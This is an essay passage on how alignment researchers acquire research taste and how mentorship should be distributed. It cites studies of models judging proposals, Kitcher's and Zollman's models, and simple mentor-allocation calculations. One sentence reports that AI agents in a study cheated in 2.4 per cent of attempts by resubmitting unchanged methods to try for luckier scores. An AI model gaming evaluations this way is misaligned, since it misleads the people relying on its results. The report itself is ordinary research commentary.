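Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' taste in alignment research more directly in *TASTE*. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate short AI-written proposals for safety research. They kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was very confident and had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings implied the same preference about 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the confident researcher 60 per cent of the time, and no other model clearly did better than guessing.

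These were the pairs on which human judgment was clearest. In the full set of ratings, researchers initially agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59 to 68 per cent among very confident judgments, but didn't rise across all judgments.

The low agreement is a problem for the defense, because experienced researchers who share a skill for recognising good projects ought to agree more often than this. A defender could reply that six months of experience is too little for mastery, and that the researchers were sometimes judging work outside their own specialty. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that taste is fairly specialised, which counts against the claim that it transfers easily.

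Baig and colleagues also used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17 per cent, someone misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful colleague can correct those errors. The larger categories were different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23 per cent), and different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21 per cent). These look more like differences of framing, and a trainee would probably learn different answers from different mentors.

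Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. A reader with habits like these could do badly on the test even after absorbing everything useful in the literature.

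Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. When given examples, models often based their predictions on which techniques a particular researcher liked. A human trainee who practises predicting a mentor's verdicts, as Nanda advises, could fall into the same habit.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the measure of taste rather than relying on a few experts. They trained a model on citation data to judge which research would have more impact. Its judgments carried over to papers from later years and to fields outside its training data. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn a transferable kind of research judgment from the written record.

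However, papers also get cited because their topics are fashionable. A system trained on citations in 2024 might well have recommended more work on sparse autoencoders, just before Nanda's team turned away from them. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) has a similar weakness because it compares models' judgments with an index built from publication data. Models generally did better when they could look up a paper's record with bibliometric tools, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures something other than taste.

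### Talking like an expert

Harry Collins, whose laboratory studies helped define tacit knowledge, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work sensibly with the people who do it. Someone with interactional expertise may be unable to do the work. The two kinds of expertise are easy to confuse in a fluent language model.

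Collins is the standard example. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea to his long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists, which began in the mid-1990s. *Faking versus making*, a blog essay, describes a test in which Collins and a physicist answered the same questions about gravitational waves without looking anything up. A jury of physicists failed to identify which answers came from Collins, a sociologist.

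Collins therefore thinks that people can learn much about a field through conversation without practising it, but he doubts that a language model can learn the same thing from text. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. According to Collins and Thorne, the physicists relied mostly on tacit knowledge built up through conversation in closed groups of experts. Models learn from written work, so they are least reliable when a field is new and much of its knowledge is still only spoken.

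Nanda's warning about quietly abandoned lines of work suggests that this is plausible for alignment. But the argument is based on what physicists said about their own decision. In the same paper, Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle instead.

Collins and Thorne used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors and the host opens another before offering a switch. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variation devised by Colin Fraser, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had written about the variation or corrected the systems by hand, not because the models reasoned better. They then invented a new variation, on which a panel of models gave starkly different answers from a panel of people, and they expect the models to catch up soon for the same reasons.

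Their explanation is hard to refute, because they can attribute a model's failures to missing understanding and its successes to human writing. Even if the explanation is right, it weakens the case for apprenticeship. If models can answer correctly once people have written enough about a problem, the necessary knowledge can be put into words, and a human beginner could read it too.

Other philosophers disagree with Collins about models. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which concerns the structure of a system's internal states and doesn't require contact with a community. Even if Budding is right, that wouldn't settle whether models can acquire what Collins says experts learn by talking to one another.

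The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do much of the practical work, but they misjudged what people in the field would accept as an answer. This is almost the reverse of Collins's position among the physicists.

### What this means for human learners

Even a model with excellent taste would not prove that a person could learn it the same way. Someone who read a paper every day for ten years would read about 3,650 papers, a tiny fraction of what a model can learn from. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could also test far more methods in two days than a fellow could in a twelve-week programme. But people usually need far fewer examples than models, so a human reader might learn something from a paper that a model would miss.

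The evidence is most useful for deciding where a beginner needs a mentor. Beginners can probably learn most of the engineering from written guides and practice. They can also learn to improve a method this way, as long as they get a trustworthy score quickly. Mentors who spend their limited hours on these skills may be neglecting the part of research that newcomers find hardest to learn elsewhere.

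Scoring also needs some supervision. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier result. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. A beginner who trusts a benchmark completely may learn to raise the score without making a model any safer.

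The models' failures at choosing problems are consistent with the claim that people need contact with a mentor to learn taste, but don't confirm it. Contact may not be enough either, because a mentor may approve work containing errors that experts can't see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks on which both people and AI agents can overlook systematic errors.

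A test on people would be more informative. The researchers who rated proposals for Baig and colleagues also wrote comments, and other AI safety researchers can request the data. One group of trainees could study only the ratings and comments, while another spent the same time discussing the proposals with the raters. Both groups would then judge new proposals on which experienced researchers from several agendas already agreed. If the first group did as well as the second, at least this part of taste would not depend on personal contact.

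## A simple model: when does tacit skill justify few mentors?

Even if such a test found that trainees need to talk with experienced researchers to learn taste, it would not show that a few excellent mentors should train most newcomers. A small calculation can show what else that conclusion depends on. Its numbers are made up, so the totals matter less than how they change when an assumption changes.

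### Twenty trainees

A field has 20 trainees and one problem to solve. It can place them all with one lead mentor or divide them equally among four lesser mentors. Trainees can solve the problem only under a right framing, and most fail even then.

The lead mentor's framing is right with probability 0.4, and if it is, each trainee succeeds with probability 0.3. Each lesser mentor's framing is right with probability 0.3, and their trainees then succeed with probability 0.2. The chance that a mentor produces at least one success is

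C = q[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

where q is the chance that the framing is right, p is each trainee's chance of success if it is, and n is the number of trainees. For the lead mentor, C is 0.4 × (1 − 0.7²⁰), or about 0.40. For a lesser mentor with five trainees, it is about 0.20. If the four lesser mentors' framings are right or wrong independently of one another, the chance of at least one success among all their trainees is

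1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ ≈ 0.59

The field does better with the lesser mentors, although each teaches less well and has a less promising framing. With 20 trainees, the lead mentor is almost certain to produce a success if the framing is right, but no amount of skill helps if the framing is wrong. Five trainees would give the lead mentor a 0.33 chance of a success, so the other 15 add only 0.07. The field would do even better if five trainees stayed with the lead mentor and the rest went to three of the lesser mentors.

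This result depends on needing only one success:

| Arrangement | At least one success | At least two | At least three | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead mentor with 20 trainees | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Four lesser mentors with 5 each | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Lead mentor and three lesser mentors with 5 each | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.5 |

One success may be enough when it is a discovery that everyone can use once published. When a field needs many competent people to carry out an agenda that researchers already trust, the average number of successes matters more, and the lead mentor does much better on that measure. Concentration therefore suits a field with an established agenda much better than one where researchers are still looking for the right agenda.

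### What would tip the balance

If the lesser mentors' framings stay independent, their trainees' chance of success has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.10, a third of the rate for the lead mentor's trainees, before concentrating mentorship is the better choice.

Losing the independence does more damage. If the four framings are all right or all wrong together, the chance of at least one success drops to 0.3 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 0.30, which is worse than the lead mentor's 0.40. If there is only some chance that they are right or wrong together, and they are otherwise independent, concentration is the better choice when that chance is above about 0.65. Four mentors who all trained under the same person could easily be that alike, so a field can have many mentors and still have little protection against a wrong framing. MATS spread its scholars over many mentors in winter 2023–24, for example,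 but more than a third of their final presentations were on mechanistic interpretability.

The lead mentor could still be the better choice if trainees' skill transfers to other framings. Suppose 5 of the 20 trainees leave, one to each of five other framings, and each framing has an independent 0.3 chance of being right. If they keep all their skill, the field's chance of a success rises from 0.40 to 0.62, slightly better than with four lesser mentors. If they keep half, it rises to 0.52. The defense's claim that skill carries over therefore matters only if some trainees actually leave, and each one who does lowers their own chance of success from 0.12 to at most 0.09.

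### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates that conflict between what suits a researcher and what suits the field. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, so they all use it. If only model-building can work, they never find the structure, even though each chose sensibly.

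In the notation used for the mentors, Kitcher takes the chance that a method succeeds with n workers to be

q(1 − e^(−kn))

where q is the method's chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. This has the same form as the formula for a mentor's trainees. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed. It is then best to divide N workers whenever

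ln q₁ − ln q₂ < kN

If k is 0.22, each chemist succeeds with probability 0.2 when the method can work. With 20 chemists and methods with chances of 0.4 and 0.3, the left side is about 0.3 and the right side about 4.5, so the chemists should divide. The best split is 11 and 9, so the method that is a third more promising gets only two extra people.

Kitcher points out that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a crowded method becomes less attractive. With the same numbers, prize-seekers would settle at 12 and 8, which is almost as good as the best split.

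Alignment trainees have weaker reasons to avoid popular agendas. Someone who leaves a popular agenda has fewer rivals for a discovery, but may also lose the mentor whose recommendation would have got them a job. Ambitious trainees may therefore choose the agendas with the best-connected mentors, leaving the others short of people.

### The case for critical mass

Kitcher also considers methods that start slowly. A few workers achieve almost nothing, but progress speeds up as more join and eventually levels off. If one method could absorb the whole workforce before levelling off, everyone should work on the best method. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its full promise, the field should divide.

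So a very small field might reasonably concentrate on one agenda, and the question is how many people an agenda needs. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, estimated this for university research groups, using the ratings from Britain's 2008 national research assessment. In most subjects, quality per researcher rose with group size up to a certain point and then rose much more slowly or not at all. Kenna and Berche explain this by the number of pairs who can talk to each other. A group of N people contains

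N(N − 1)/2

pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, but nobody can talk properly with an unlimited number of colleagues.

They define critical mass as half the group size at which quality stops rising steeply. It came to about 13 people in physics, 6 in applied mathematics and at most 2 in pure mathematics. For computer science they found three possible values, about 6, 16 and 25, which they take as a sign that the field contains subfields with different ways of working. Alignment may well be similar, since a theorist needs fewer colleagues than someone who trains large models.

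The figures are less certain than they look because Kenna and Berche calculated critical mass from the bend in a fitted line and did not observe groups failing below it. Good groups also attract more people, which Kenna and Berche accept as part of the explanation for the link between group size and quality, but not the main part. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later defence of their theory, reports that several citation analyses found no evidence for the traditional idea of a threshold below which research is poor.

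Even if the figures are right, they don't support having few mentors. The groups consist of colleagues who talk to one another, so a group of 16 could include five mentors who disagree about framing. Kenna and Berche recommend that new money go to medium-sized groups before large ones. In the highest estimate for computer science, the steep climb ends at about 49 people. MATS estimated a few years ago that alignment had 500 technical researchers, enough to fill ten groups of that size.

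Studies of individual laboratories also give a reason to have more leaders. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, surveyed 398 heads of life-science groups in Britain and counted their papers over five years. Doubling the size of a group was associated with only about 50 per cent more papers. Larger groups did not seem less efficient, since each extra member added about two papers whatever the group's size, but the fitted line started at about ten papers for a head with no group. Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers by funding more heads with small groups, unless a junior researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a head.

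They warn that recruiting more heads would probably lower their average quality, which is the same trade-off that the 20 trainees face. Their study also counts papers, which are a poor measure of how well students were trained. A head with two students might publish more papers per person than a head with ten, but teach each student less.

A large group has one advantage in changing direction. If a new method needs many workers before it shows results, one person who switches to it alone achieves nothing, so no one has a reason to go first. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors solve this problem by taking their students with them. Nanda's group may be an example, because a whole team and a stream of trainees moved to the new agenda together. A lone junior researcher with the same doubts about sparse autoencoders could hardly have started a new agenda. But this benefit depends on having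 several directors, because if one director leads nearly everyone, a change of mind moves the whole field from one agenda to another.

### Shared standards and bad supervision

Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct answer, and the calculation about the 20 trainees assumes that alignment researchers can too. But much alignment work has no clear test of correctness. If four mentors train people with four different ideas of what counts as progress, a trainee may solve the problem and fail to convince anyone outside the group. The four lesser mentors' advantage would disappear if the field overlooked about a third of the solutions it would otherwise have had. Trainees of a single mentor can at least read, criticise and build on one another's work.

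This is a good argument for common standards. But when a single mentor supplies them, people share a framing, which may help them recognise a real success but also makes them more likely to accept a false one. For a method meant to keep a powerful AI under control, accepting a false success could be worse than missing a real one. Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods are another way to get common standards, as long as each group contains some people who can judge the next group's work.

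Poor supervision is a more practical worry. The calculation treats a failed project as harmless, but a weak mentor can let a trainee spend months on a question that others have quietly abandoned, or publish a mistaken result that others rely on. A trainee may also leave research because of a failure that a better mentor would have stopped early.

That is primarily a reason to screen mentors and have experienced ones check on new ones, and only secondarily a reason to have few. MATS could be selective in winter 2024–25 because prospective mentors wanted almost three times as many scholars as it expected to accept. A field should concentrate its training if nearly every additional mentor would do harm. To find out whether that was true of its own mentors, a programme would have to compare the trainees of its highest- and lowest-rated ones.

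### Temporary diversity

Researchers change their framing as they hear about results. In models published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how this can go wrong. The scientists in them choose between two methods without knowing how often each succeeds. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of some colleagues. A run of bad luck can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds.

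Zollman found that groups whose members saw fewer of one another's results were more likely to settle on the better method, because some members kept using it for longer. Strong prior opinions had a similar effect. But groups whose members had strong opinions and also saw few results often failed to agree at all. Disagreement helped when it lasted long enough for a fair trial and then ended. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of helping teams solve problems work like this, including individual reluctance to change and sparse social networks.

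This gives inherited framings a possible use. A trainee who has absorbed a mentor's view of the problem may keep working on an unfashionable agenda after a discouraging result, as the geologist Alexander du Toit did with continental drift in the 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for his persistence. But such loyalty protects a field only if people are loyal to different mentors. If most of them trained under one mentor, they will persist with the same view. And where no experiment can decide between two framings, the disagreement may never end.

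Zollman's result is a weak basis for telling researchers to communicate less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the advantage of sparse communication depends on the model's settings and matters mainly for hard problems. In other cases, sparse communication only slows researchers down.

His main historical example is also in doubt. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on acid, though bacteria cause most of them. On the usual account, they gave up the bacterial hypothesis because an influential 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reviews the English-language literature from the decade before that study and concludes that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis. Earlier bacterial experiments had failed to replicate, and treatments that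 reduced acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that convincing examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find in the history of science.

So there is little reason to keep one mentor's trainees away from another's. It seems safer to let them hear everything and make sure some have the funding and support to continue an agenda that others have dropped.

### How quickly mentors multiply

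A defender of concentration can object that the four lesser mentors may not exist yet. Suppose a field has ten mentors, each of whom takes four trainees a year, and a tenth of the trainees become mentors two years later. If nobody retires, the number of mentors in year t is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + 0.4Mₜ₋₂

Over six years this gives 10, 10, 14, 18, 23.6 and 30.8 mentors, where the fractions are averages. Growth then settles at about 31 per cent a year. If only a twentieth of trainees become mentors, the field has about 19 in the sixth year instead of 31.

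On these assumptions, a shortage of mentors justifies concentrating mentorship for only a few years, and training people who will teach is what ends the shortage. This is also a reason not to give each good mentor as many trainees as possible. A mentor with eight trainees produces no more new mentors than one with four if the larger group halves each trainee's chance of becoming a mentor.

However, the new mentors all belong to the founders' lineages. Of the 30.8 mentors in year six, 10 are founders, 16 trained directly under a founder, and about 5 trained under one of those 16. If mentors pass on their framings along with their skill, the field has three times as many mentors as it started with but may have no more than ten independent framings, or fewer if the founders already agreed with one another.

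A field can add lineages by recruiting mentors from outside. If two outsiders join each year from the second year and take trainees at the same rate, there are about 46 mentors by year six, and a third of them are outsiders or trace their training to one. Ngo thought most of the best potential mentors were not yet working on alignment, so there may be outsiders to recruit. Nanda warned that taste translates poorly from other fields, so outsiders would probably be worse mentors at first. But the calculation with 20 trainees shows that a worse mentor with an independent framing can still be worth having.

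The founders' own trainees can also start something new. Woo and Shibayama found that doctoral supervisors in fast-changing fields produced more future supervisors when their students strayed further from the supervisor's topic, while those in slow-changing fields produced fewer. This may be because more capable students strayed further in fields with many openings, but the results don't suggest that a young field has to keep trainees on their mentor's topic to get enough mentors.

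### Keeping the contact

Trainees can have personal contact with an expert without spending all their time under that expert's influence. The simplest change is to give each trainee a second mentor from another lineage. Life scientists with two dissimilar mentors were somewhat more likely to go on to train others, although selection could explain that. The second mentor could take two of the 12 hours of mentor contact that MATS sets as a minimum per programme, leaving ten for the first. Two hours won't teach a trainee another way of working, but they may be enough for the second mentor to question an assumption that everyone in the trainee's stream shares. The second mentor could also write a reference, so the trainee would risk less by disagreeing with the first.

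A rotation, in which trainees work under one mentor and then another, goes further but has larger drawbacks. Splitting a twelve-week fellowship in half would leave about six hours with each mentor and hardly enough time for a trainee to learn from a failed project. Rotations make more sense in a six- or twelve-month extension, when a trainee has one finished project to compare with the next. Trainees who took to the first agenda would lose some momentum, and their new mentors would need time to bring them up to date.

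Short visits seem better suited to teaching a particular technique. A week in another laboratory might be enough to learn a difficult experimental method, without the visitor having to adopt the host's agenda. It would teach less about research taste, because few decisions about what to work on show their results within a week.

Recorded working sessions, like those Nanda publishes, take the least mentor time per trainee. If recordings of the lead mentor raised the success rate of the lesser mentors' trainees from 0.2 to 0.25, the field's chance of at least one success would rise from 0.59 to about 0.65. But if everyone also adopted the lead mentor's framing, the chance would fall to about 0.40, no matter how much their technique improved. Recordings of researchers from two agendas working through the same puzzling result and arguing about what to try next would carry less of that risk. Recordings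 can't give viewers feedback, so both kinds work better alongside an ordinary mentor than as a replacement.

A field doesn't need every trainee to change mentors. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled communities of "followers", who build on approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks", who avoid them. They found that mixed communities were ideal in many areas of research, partly because mavericks led followers to accomplish more. A programme could therefore leave most of its trainees with their first mentor and help a minority to switch. Those who switch take a risk that mainly benefits others, so the programme should probably compensate them, for instance by guaranteeing them a longer stipend before they apply for jobs.
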